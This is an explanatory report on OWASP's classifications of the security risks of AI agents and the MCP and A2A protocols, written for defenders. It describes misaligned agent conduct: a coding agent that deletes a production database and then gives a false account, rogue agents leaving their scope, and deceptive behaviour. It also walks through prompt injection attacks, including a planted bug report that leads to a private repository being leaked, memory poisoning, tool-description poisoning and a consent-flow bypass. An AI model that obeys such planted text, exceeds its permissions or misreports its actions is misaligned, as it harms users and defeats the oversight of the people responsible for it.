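# How OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI classify the security risks of AI agents and their protocols

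## Agent protocols and OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools that can search files, query a database, send mail or run code. Developers used to write a separate connection for every tool, but many now use shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI applications find and call outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents describe themselves to one another and hand over tasks.

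Much of the vocabulary for what can go wrong in such systems comes from two organisations. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security and is best known for its Top 10 list of risks to web applications. A newer list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), covers applications built on large language models (LLMs). The Top 10 lists are meant to raise awareness and don't set requirements or certify anything, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a baseline, as Respan's *owasp llm top 10* (2026) notes. A separate guide, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, does advertise an AI security certification. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group, hosted by the standards organisation OASIS Open, whose member companies write shared guidance on securing AI systems,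 including MCP.

### Where outside text reaches the model

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise a project's open bug reports. The assistant is an AI application connected to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to AI applications over MCP. This server provides access to the project's issue tracker. The application requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The application places this list and the developer's request in the model's context window, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model selects a tool and writes a call, which the application sends to the server. The server queries the tracker and returns the result, which the application adds to the context so that the model can write its summary or make another call.

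Outside text has now entered the model's context twice. The server's author wrote the tool descriptions, and the reply includes text that strangers wrote in bug reports.

With A2A, the assistant might pass a job to another company's agent, such as one that checks software licences. It first fetches that agent's card, a structured file listing what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The assistant's model reads the card and decides to delegate, and the assistant sends the task as a message. The remote agent works with its own model and tools, which the assistant cannot see, and may ask a question before it returns a result. The assistant's model reads the card, any question and the result, and the remote agent's model reads the task, so each side takes in text from a party it does not control.

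### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, and programmers have largely solved it with parameterized queries. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker types database code into a form field, and a poorly written program runs it. A parameterized query sends the command and the user's values separately, so the database treats any code in the values as data.

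A language model has no such second channel. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the retrieved documents and the tool replies all arrive as one sequence of tokens, the small units in which a model reads text. Formatting can mark the source of each part, and training can make a model favour the developer's part, but this is a learned tendency that no other component enforces. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 text also notes that no clean equivalent of the parameterized query exists. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that, as a result, "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero".

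Prompt injection is input that makes a model act in ways its developer did not intend. In direct injection, the input comes from the user, typically as a request to ignore earlier instructions. Users can also do this by accident. The blogger chipkkang9, in *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, gives the example of a user who pastes in a log file or an email that contains instruction-like text.

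Indirect injection arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and the protocols matter most for this kind of attack. The 2026 edition describes a form that closely matches the bug-report example. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from the Japanese firm NTTデータ先端技術 (NTT Data Intellilink), quotes it as describing an attacker who plants text in a "low-privilege but trusted channel" such as an issue tracker or a support ticket. Anyone may file a bug report, so the attacker files one asking AI assistants to copy a private repository into a public comment. When the developer asks for a summary, the assistant reads the request and may follow it using the developer's credentials, so the attacker needs no access to the repository.

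The new edition also covers instructions that attackers hide in images or audio, and injections that are saved in an agent's long-term memory and affect every later session that reads from it. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told ReversingLabs that three years earlier prompt injection had looked comparable to SQL injection, a problem developers could mostly avoid with care. He no longer thinks so, and neither does OWASP's Ariel Fogel, who called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

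### The ten entries

OWASP first published the LLM list in 2023, followed it with a 2025 edition dated November 2024, and released the current one at the start of August 2026. The current edition renames and widens one category and keeps the other nine, but eight of the ten moved to a different position.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model act against its developer's intentions |
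| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data escapes through an answer, a log or a tool call |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An outside model, dataset or other component is not what it appears to be |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with the data a model learns from or retrieves |
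| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests exhaust the service or run up its costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or a program acts on a plausible wrong answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions or tool schemas meant to stay out of sight |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Attackers exploit the similarity search that picks documents for the model |
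| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Another program runs or displays the model's output unchecked |

OWASP's document includes a diagram that arranges the ten entries in concentric rings, which the Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) describes in some detail in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*. The outer ring holds ways into a system, the centre holds the resulting harms, and the space between holds amplifiers, which turn a small failure into a large one. Excessive agency is one of the amplifiers. A single attack can therefore involve several entries. The malicious bug report is prompt injection when the assistant reads it, excessive agency if the assistant did not need access to the private repository, and sensitive information disclosure once the code is public.

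MCP has no entry of its own in the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The closest earlier entry was "Insecure Plugin Design" in the 2023 list, which OWASP dropped in 2025 and divided between excessive agency (what a tool may do) and supply chain (where it came from). A hostile MCP server now falls under supply chain because of its origin and under prompt injection because of its method. OWASP limits the list to the model as a component inside an application, and covers models that act, with tools and memory, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. That limit is hard to maintain when the third-ranked entry is about acting, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

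### How votes and incidents produced the 2026 ranking

Every earlier edition relied only on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also tested that judgement against real-world incidents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). The team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to analyse them. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to categorise. The practitioners' vote counts for about 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for about 25%.

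The project leaders told ReversingLabs that they chose this split because the list is a consensus product and they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of hundreds of people. They said that a quarter of the weight is enough for the data to move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from that judgement.

The invented scores below illustrate how strongly such a weighting protects a favourite. For the sum, votes and incidents are assumed to share one scale from 0 to 10.

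| Invented risk | Vote | Incidents | 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7.75 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7.25 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.50 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

A ranks last on incidents alone but first in the combined score, where B would only tie with A even if it scored a perfect 10 for incidents. An entry that leads in the vote stays ahead unless its rival's incident score is higher by more than three times that lead. The incident data still has some effect, since C overtakes D despite a worse vote. With equal weights, A would drop to third.

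OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications differs from a ranking based on incident counts alone. Prompt injection kept first place, although it would have fallen out of the top ten on raw incident counts. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap of any risk, and rose only from ninth to seventh.

### What the low count for prompt injection can mean

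OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The security vendor Invicti goes further in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and treats the count as a measure of defensive spending.

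That may well be right. Few airliners crash, and nobody treats this as a reason to spend less on maintenance. But aviation investigators can also look at the number of flights, the near misses and the record of badly run airlines. A low count of incidents has at least three possible explanations: defences stop most injections, practitioners fear injection more than it deserves, or injections succeed and go unreported. Distinguishing between them would require figures for attempted and successful attacks, and a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended applications with similar exposure. If defences explain the low count, the poorly defended applications should suffer far more injections. Public vulnerability databases do not record failed attacks, so they cannot provide that comparison.

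The rest of the ranking gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Security teams also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure scores high in both the vote and the incident record, so effort alone evidently does not eliminate incidents. The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are refining their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if teams fail to keep hostile text from swaying the model but block the action that follows, which leaves no incident to report. In that case, however, the low count is evidence of containment, not of better resistance to injection.

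Missing reports are at least as plausible a cause. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw in a named product, not how often anyone exploited it. An injection against one company's in-house agent involves no product version for others to patch. The operator of a hosted service can change a filter without announcing it, and a victim may never learn that a paragraph in a web page caused an agent's odd action. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, was already complaining about press reports that drew trends in SQL injection from data based on CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws. CVE's maintainers openly admitted that they did not promise to cover every public disclosure.

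Classification could further lower the figure for prompt injection, even if the database included every attack. If a classifier assigns each incident to one category, a data leak that began with an injected instruction may well be filed under sensitive information disclosure, because the leak is what the victim noticed and reported. Ranking causes and harms in one table makes this more likely.

The incident data neither confirms nor refutes prompt injection's first-place ranking. The case for it rests on practitioners' experience and the lack of a boundary inside the context window. These are reasonable grounds for a warning, but the earlier editions relied on the same ones.

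Misinformation calls for similar care in the other direction. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reads the gap as a sign that practitioners think about attackers and overlook failures in which the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. OWASP's reasoning supports this, because a wrong answer becomes a wrong action once a model's output drives tool calls. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that files a critical ticket for a flaw it has made up, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. But collections of AI harms tend to draw on press reports, and reporters can easily spot and understand a confident falsehood. The category is also very broad. Some of its high count probably comes from visibility, and a quarter-weight is a defensible hedge against that, even if it ranks the entry lower than the record alone would.

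### The rise of excessive agency

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Respan gives an example of each: an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail, a tool meant for reading a database that logs in with an account that can change and delete records, and an agent that carries out a high-impact action without anyone having to confirm it. OWASP's entry covers the resulting damage whether an attacker's text, an ambiguous request or a mistake by the model triggered it.

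Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, a move supported by both the vote and the incidents. OWASP says the reason is that agents are now where the damage occurs. NTT Data Intellilink found no major additions to the entry's text and concluded that a foreseen danger had begun to appear in practice. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents with memory, file access and permissions had become normal by 2026.

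Unbounded consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth, one more than the risk that several write-ups, including Invicti's, call the biggest climber on the list. Agents help explain this rise too. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, with retries whenever a step fails. According to Eric, OWASP says that tool protocols such as MCP multiply consumption and warns that the usual limits on the number of requests are no longer enough. An attacker can run up the victim's bill with one cheap message.

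Many of the people who explain these rankings also sell products in the field. Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's release, a founder of Zenity, which sells security for agents, praises the third-place ranking of excessive agency. Three-quarters of the ranking is based on a vote, and people who work on a problem all day are likely to rate it highly, though this does not make the ranking wrong.

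Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the entry outright. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it makes it both less capable and less secure. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. That approach helps with reversible errors, but it does little once a repository has been made public or a database has been deleted, and excess permissions do the most harm in those cases.

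### Assuming that attackers will fool the model

The advice throughout the ten entries is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attacker succeeds, and to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled." Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, explained the reasoning to ReversingLabs. Nobody can guarantee what a model will do with untrusted input, but permissions determine what it can reach afterwards, and ordinary software can enforce permissions exactly.

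OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. Constantin summarises a more detailed list from Wilson: read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests that run under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint between the model and every downstream system, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. The checkpoint has to be conventional code that checks each call just before it runs, because a second model would read the same hostile text and could also be manipulated by it.

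For the coding assistant, this means a credential that can read only one project's bug reports. The model still reads the planted paragraph and may try to follow it, but the call to copy the private repository fails because the credential does not cover that repository. Running the assistant under the developer's identity would not be enough by itself, because the developer can open the private repository, so the task needs narrower permissions than the developer has. Even with those permissions, the attacker could manipulate the summary, for instance by having the assistant leave out a serious bug, and limits on tools would not stop the developer from believing it.

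## OWASP's taxonomy of agentic threats, 2025

Excessive agency is the main entry in the Top 10 for LLM Applications that deals with models that take actions. In December 2024, OWASP set up a separate group, the Agentic Security Initiative, for systems whose whole purpose is to act. OWASP (2024) said the group's threat modelling would include supply-chain risks, such as those from the tools agents depend on.

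The group's first guide was OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), subtitled *Threats and Mitigations*, a taxonomy that sorts named threats by where they arise in a system. OWASP published the first edition on 17 February 2025 with 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15. Torkura (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, gives that count in slides that excerpt the first edition, and a reader's review called *Agent Security* lists 15 names that match today's T1 to T15 almost word for word. In December 2025, version 1.1 added T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, and T17, Supply Chain Compromise. The initiative's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, called it a "minor update" that brought the taxonomy into line with their new Top 10 for agents. The change was larger for users of MCP and A2A, because none of the first 15 threats was specifically about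 protocols.

The T-numbers label the threats without ranking them. OWASP does not describe basing the numbers on a vote or a count of incidents. The contributors, many of whom work for security vendors or large software companies, drew on earlier taxonomies from the US standards institute NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academics and industry.

The evidence is mostly illustrative. Only a handful of the taxonomy's 66 short attack scenarios describe reported events. One of these involves a military drone that treated its operator's abort command as an obstacle, but the US Air Force colonel who told the story in 2023 later said it had been a thought experiment. In July 2025, OWASP (2025) wrote that "standards must be built on evidence" and that every threat had a sample implementation on GitHub. Five months later, version 1.1 still described these samples as work in progress. The samples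 are deliberately vulnerable agents, which can show that an attack works but not how often anyone tries it.

### A reference architecture and six questions

Threat modelling means working out what can go wrong in a system, and what to do about it, before anyone attacks it. OWASP starts from a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent's parts. An application takes in a request in ordinary language, and one or more language models reason about it. The application calls functions, local tools or remote services, and uses supporting services, mainly long-term memory and a searchable document database. A system with several agents adds the messages between them and sometimes a coordinating agent. OWASP looks for threats at each part but leaves out general ones that its other guides already cover.

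Security engineers already had methods for modeling threats. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. With MAESTRO, which Ken Huang set out in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework MAESTRO*, engineers divide an agent system into seven layers and look for threats within and between them.

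OWASP adopted neither STRIDE nor MAESTRO. STRIDE is based on conventional software flaws and needs extending to fit AI. MAESTRO fits agents but also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, and OWASP wanted only the agentic ones. OWASP also worried that a formal method would put newcomers off. It still advises teams to choose whatever method suits them and points out MAESTRO's extensions for agents. Huang, who created MAESTRO, is a core contributor to the taxonomy.

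Readers find the threats that concern them through six questions, which OWASP calls the decision path. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats.

| Question | Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plan or objectives |
| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent pursues a goal by harmful or deceptive means |
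| | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning | False or hostile entries in memory shape later decisions |
| | T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | A false statement spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
| 3. Does it act through tools, commands or outside integrations? | T2 Tool misuse | The agent uses permitted tools for an attacker's purpose |
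| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions to gain more access |
| | T4 Resource overload | Requests exhaust computing power, memory or outside services |
| | T11 Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and code attacks | The agent writes or runs hostile code |
| | T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits an exchange over MCP or A2A |
| | T17 Supply chain compromise | A model, library, tool or other component is harmful |
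| 4. Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as a user, an agent or a service |
| 5. Does it need human involvement? | T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | Reviewers face more requests than they can judge |
| | T15 Human manipulation | A compromised agent misleads a person who trusts it |
| 6. Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 Agent communication poisoning | False information enters the messages between agents |
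| | T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent works inside the system |
| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the trust and delegation between agents |

OWASP defines some threats inconsistently. Its summary says that T7 arises without direct malicious input, while the longer description attributes it partly to attackers who use prompt injection. This inconsistency can affect whether a team investigating T7 looks for an intruder or a badly specified goal.

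### Poisoned memory, misused tools, altered goals and false messages

An agent with long-term memory saves notes in one session and reads them in another. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false note into that memory, and the agent later treats it as its own knowledge. OWASP describes an attacker who keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory records charter flights as free. The agent then books them without taking payment. If several users share the memory, one attacker can affect everyone else's sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that a poisoned entry can lie dormant across sessions until a later task retrieves it, so tests of single exchanges can miss it. The travel attack also depends on the booking system letting the agent decide whether a flight costs money. A price check in ordinary code would stop the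 fraud even with the false rule still in memory.

Tool misuse happens within the permissions the agent already has. In one scenario, an attacker persuades a customer service agent to look up the records of high-value customers and send them out through an automated email system. If the agent's job includes reading records and sending email, no access check fails. The harm comes from doing the two in sequence, so a useful control has to apply to the sequence, for instance by blocking mail to outside addresses once the agent has opened customer records.

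Goal manipulation targets the agent's plan. OWASP treats it as an extension of prompt injection because the injected text can change what the agent pursues over many steps. In the gradual plan injection scenario, an attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time. Each looks like a reasonable part of the work, and the agent drifts from its original task while its reasoning still appears logical.

These categories overlap heavily. In one OWASP example, an office assistant has access to a user's email, files and calendar. Under tool misuse (T2), injected instructions make the assistant search for sensitive data and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. Under goal manipulation (T6), instructions in an email make the assistant chain its tools to send data out when the user only wanted a summary. These are essentially the same attack, with T6 describing how it begins and T2 describing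 what the agent does next. A team can use both labels to look for weak points, but it will count some attacks twice if it counts them by T-number.

Agent communication poisoning works because one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In OWASP's example of an automated expenses system, an attacker exploits a misconfigured channel between agents and makes the system generate false reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals. *Agents of Chaos* warns that messages which look harmless one by one can combine into malicious behaviour that monitoring each agent separately would miss.

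### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the requester and is tricked into using them on the requester's behalf. In OWASP's example, an agent is allowed to run database queries but does not properly check the user's input and credentials. An attacker asks the agent for records that the attacker has no right to access, and the agent sends the query under its own account. The database enforces its access rules correctly, but it checks the agent's rights instead of the attacker's and returns the records.

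OWASP recommends limiting what the agent may do for a user and checking that the user who wrote the prompt is authorized to take the action. The check stops a dishonest user but not a planted instruction like the one in the malicious bug report, because the developer who asks for the summary has that authorization.

Torkura's slides give the confused deputy as an example of privilege compromise (T3), but the problem can also arise between agents. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a coding assistant that leaks its powerful GitHub token to a less privileged agent when it hands over a task. An attacker then sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the inherited token to make a private repository public.

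### T16 and the protocols

T16 is the taxonomy's main entry for MCP and A2A. OWASP defines it as attacks that exploit flaws in such protocols and lead to unauthorised actions. These flaws include ways to bypass consent or hijack an agent's context. The longer description lists the causes as loosely enforced specifications, missing input validation and weak identity binding (no reliable link between a message and its sender). MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, a community playbook, combines OWASP's original 15 threats with others numbered T16 to T47, so "T16" cited without an edition could refer to a different threat.

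OWASP gives three scenarios:

- **Consent flow:** A malicious agent takes part in an A2A exchange that includes a consent step for sensitive actions such as deleting data. Validation checks are missing, so the agent approves the deletion itself and no user ever has to agree.
- **Injected MCP response:** An attacker intercepts a server's response or writes one, and adds hostile context or tool metadata. The agent takes the addition for a trusted part of the protocol and runs backend operations that nobody intended.
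- **Misleading tool description:** An attacker puts a false or overly broad description into a shared tool registry. Another agent believes it, calls the tool, and leaks sensitive data or triggers a privileged operation.

The consent attack exploits a conventional software flaw and has a conventional fix, which is to make the system that deletes the data get the user's approval through a channel other agents cannot write to. The MCP scenario combines two problems, tampering in transit and a hostile server. Encryption prevents the first but not the second, because a hostile server can send its own response over an encrypted connection. The misleading description, a form of tool poisoning, doesn't require breaking the protocol. The attacker puts misleading text in the field meant for describing tools, and the model relies on it.

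For T16, OWASP recommends strong authentication between agents, validation of all protocol data including tool metadata, tight limits on what agents may delegate, logs of messages and tool calls, and encryption. Its playbooks, which are longer lists of countermeasures, add digital signatures on agent cards and tool definitions. They also include sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the damage a tool can do. OWASP considers sandboxes especially important for tools called over MCP or A2A, because such calls may bypass the user interface and human oversight. It also recommends isolating agents that produce suspicious traffic, such as a sudden spike in MCP calls.

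Authentication and encryption establish who sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit. A signature does the same for a tool description, but an attacker can sign a false one. Validation can reject a response of the wrong type or length, but a text field can hold a malicious sentence and still be valid. Protection against a malicious server or a false description therefore depends mostly on narrow delegation and sandboxing.

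OWASP places T16 under the question about tools, although the threat's name includes the word "inter-agent". This placement suits MCP, which OWASP describes as an interface between an agent and a tool. If T16 were listed under question 6, a team with a single agent would answer "no" and miss the MCP threat. The placement suits A2A less well, because A2A connects agents. OWASP's overview assigns T16 to the playbooks on tools and authentication, although neither playbook's heading mentions it. The overview does not assign T16 to the playbook on multi-agent communication, even though that playbook calls for the message authentication and encryption needed to address the threat.

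T16 is hard to distinguish from T12, agent communication poisoning. T12 plausibly concerns false content, and T16 the rules of the exchange. An authenticated agent that sends an invented sales figure in a well-formed message would be T12, and an agent that skips an approval step would be T16. OWASP's own scenarios don't follow this division. In one T12 scenario, an attacker exploits weaknesses in communication protocols to intercept and modify messages, while the misleading tool description under T16 is false content.

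Other classifications separate some of the threats that OWASP groups under T16. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) sorts threats by the interface where they occur, so it places attacks through MCP tool responses between agent and tool, and consensus poisoning between agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies the categories of OWASP's later Top 10 and distinguishes tampering with a message in transit between agents from a hostile component such as an MCP server. These distinctions are more useful to a defender than a single label, because an intercepted message and a hostile server need different defences.

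### How supply chain became a threat of its own

T17 covers compromised or otherwise harmful components, including models, libraries, tools and build environments. But a few pages earlier in version 1.1, OWASP says "we have not introduced a new threat or vulnerability" for this subject, because the supply chain entry in the LLM list already covers it, and that it plans further research. That passage contradicts the addition of T17 and is almost certainly left over from the first edition.

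The old position followed from the taxonomy's scope, since tampered libraries were a familiar problem long before agents. OWASP justifies T17 by arguing that agents make the problem worse because they run for a long time, keep state, call tools on their own and pass work to other agents, so one bad component can set off a chain of actions. All of this was already true in February 2025, and real events and the need to match another OWASP list appear to have prompted the change. By December, OWASP had the Amazon Q incident to cite as its first T17 scenario, and it was releasing a Top 10 for agents with a supply chain entry that would otherwise have had no direct counterpart in the taxonomy.

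The other T17 scenario, the Replit incident, fits that category poorly. OWASP attributes it to weak separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts, and mentions no compromised component.

The rest of the document shows other signs of piecemeal revision. The introduction to the mitigations mentions five playbooks, but six follow. Cross-references use the 2025 LLM list's numbering, which is now out of date. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos said the initiative planned to update the older agentic documents.

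The added supply-chain work is substantive. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts tool and plugin integrity among the strongest areas of OWASP's agentic guidance as a whole, along with memory poisoning, communication between agents and approval workflows. It also identifies gaps, including attacks on GPU hardware and threats specific to agents that continue to learn through reinforcement.

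### Established controls and immature ones

Most of the mitigations are older than AI agents: minimal permissions, role-based access control, short-lived credentials, sandboxes, rate limits, tamper-resistant logs, signed software and inventories of components. Logs and inventories prevent less than limits on access and execution do, but they help a team find out what happened and which systems a bad component has reached.

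Other recommendations depend on methods that researchers are still developing. For misaligned and deceptive behaviour, OWASP suggests deception detection, which includes checking whether an agent behaves consistently, using models to verify its statements and staging attacks to see how it responds. OWASP says this threat is "at an early stage" and that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some work on it. For rogue agents, an obvious safeguard would be attestation, cryptographic proof that an agent is running the unmodified model its operator claims. OWASP acknowledges that such mechanisms for LLMs "do not yet exist" and instead recommends controlled hosting, regular red teaming and monitoring. A company can control the hosting of its own agents, but A2A is also meant for reaching agents that other companies host.

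OWASP gives no similar warnings for several other methods that need them. It recommends "probabilistic truth-checking" before an agent saves new knowledge, but this check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. Trust scores can favour an attacker who behaves well until the score is high. Requiring several agents to agree adds little protection if they all run the same model and read the same poisoned text.

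Authentication between agents, the first defence listed for T16, is only partly established. Checking a cryptographic key is routine, but it is much less clear who should issue identities to agents from different companies and how much to trust each identity. Sotiropoulos calls identity, naming and trust models for agents "emerging but immature".

Human approval is an old control too, and OWASP recommends it for high-risk actions, code that runs with elevated privileges, and financial, medical or administrative tool calls. But T10 describes attackers who flood reviewers with requests until the reviewers approve them without proper scrutiny. To counter this, OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, leaving the rest to people, and using AI trust scores to order the queue. An attacker who can make a dangerous request look routine may then avoid human review.

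## OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, alongside version 1.1 of its threat taxonomy. The list is a shorter starting point for people who build agents or decide whether to deploy them, while the taxonomy suits engineers modelling a system in detail. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts contributed to the list.

A separate board reviewed the work. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, its members included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, and staff from Cisco and Oracle. Another member, Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services (AWS), also helps lead CoSAI, so the two organisations' classifications aren't wholly independent. Sotiropoulos reports that OWASP also consulted potential users of the list, including Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's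 financial regulator.

The identity company Auth0 describes the entries as ranked from most to least critical. OWASP's launch announcements include no vote totals or incident counts to support that order, and the formula for combining votes with incidents did not appear until the 2026 LLM list. It is therefore safer to treat the entry numbers as labels than as measurements of risk.

### The ten entries

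The examples below come mostly from Sotiropoulos's slides. Some are hypothetical.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to achieve | An agent asked to summarise an email thread sends the thread and its attachments to an outsider |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent stays within its permissions but uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Asked to "clean old items", an agent deletes valid records |
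| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have inherited or kept | A minor agent receives a powerful credential during a handover and uses it for an attacker |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component from a third party is malicious, compromised or altered on its way to the agent | An agent loads a tool whose description contains hidden instructions |
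| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that an attacker has shaped | Auto-GPT, an early agent program, reads a web page, runs the script it recommends and gives the attacker control of the host computer |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory or retrieved documents distorts later decisions | Text planted in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini affects its answers weeks later |
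| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages without adequate checks on sender, integrity or meaning | A fake agent copies a real one's description and receives its messages |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and grows | A false alarm leads a chain of defence agents to shut down a healthy network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person accepts a harmful recommendation because the agent seems reliable | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment after an agent reports that its checks succeeded |
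| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended function or authorised scope and causes harm | A coding agent deletes a production database and gives a false account of what happened |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote at the launch that "these are not theoretical risks." Their post names an incident for six of the ten entries, but none for ASI03, ASI08, ASI09 or ASI07, the entry closest to A2A. Four of the six incidents were attacks demonstrated by security researchers: EchoLeak, the GitHub MCP exploit, and the attacks on Auto-GPT and Gemini. A demonstration proves that a weakness exists in a real product, which most scenarios in the taxonomy don't, but it doesn't show that criminals have used it. The other two incidents, involving Amazon Q and Replit, were outside a researcher's control.

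### Least agency and least privilege

Least privilege is an old security principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. The new list adds least agency, which limits how freely an agent acts on the access it has. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes least agency as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

Suppose two agents pay a company's suppliers with identical credentials and the same spending limit. One sends each payment as soon as its model judges the invoice valid, while the other prepares the payment and waits for a person to confirm it. A permissions review would not reveal this difference, but a forged invoice could cost the company money much faster through the first agent. Least agency can also mean using no agent for part of a job. If a fixed script fetches the bug reports and the model only summarises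 them, the model cannot choose another repository.

Least agency is harder to audit than permissions, which an administrator can export and compare with a policy, because autonomy has no agreed unit. A company would have to choose proxies, such as which tool calls need approval or how many steps an agent may take alone. Even an approval requirement can become ineffective if people confirm everything, which is the problem behind ASI09.

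### ASI04: components that change while the agent runs

Conventional supply-chain security concentrates on the libraries and other files that developers put into a product before release. An agent also loads components while it runs. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* lists models, prompt templates, tool definitions, agent cards, agent registries, and the MCP and A2A interfaces. A security scan before release cannot inspect components that the agent downloads later, such as a new tool description.

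Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes two cases from OWASP's 2026 review of the field. The package postmark-mcp, an MCP server, went through fifteen harmless versions before its publisher added one line of code that sent data out. Anyone who carefully reviewed an early version would have been right to approve it, but an update would still have exposed them. Many agent frameworks reach their language models through another package, LiteLLM. In March 2026 a backdoored version of it stayed on the Python package index for about three hours, and the package had nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. A download does not necessarily mean a compromised machine, but the figure gives some idea of how far one component can spread.

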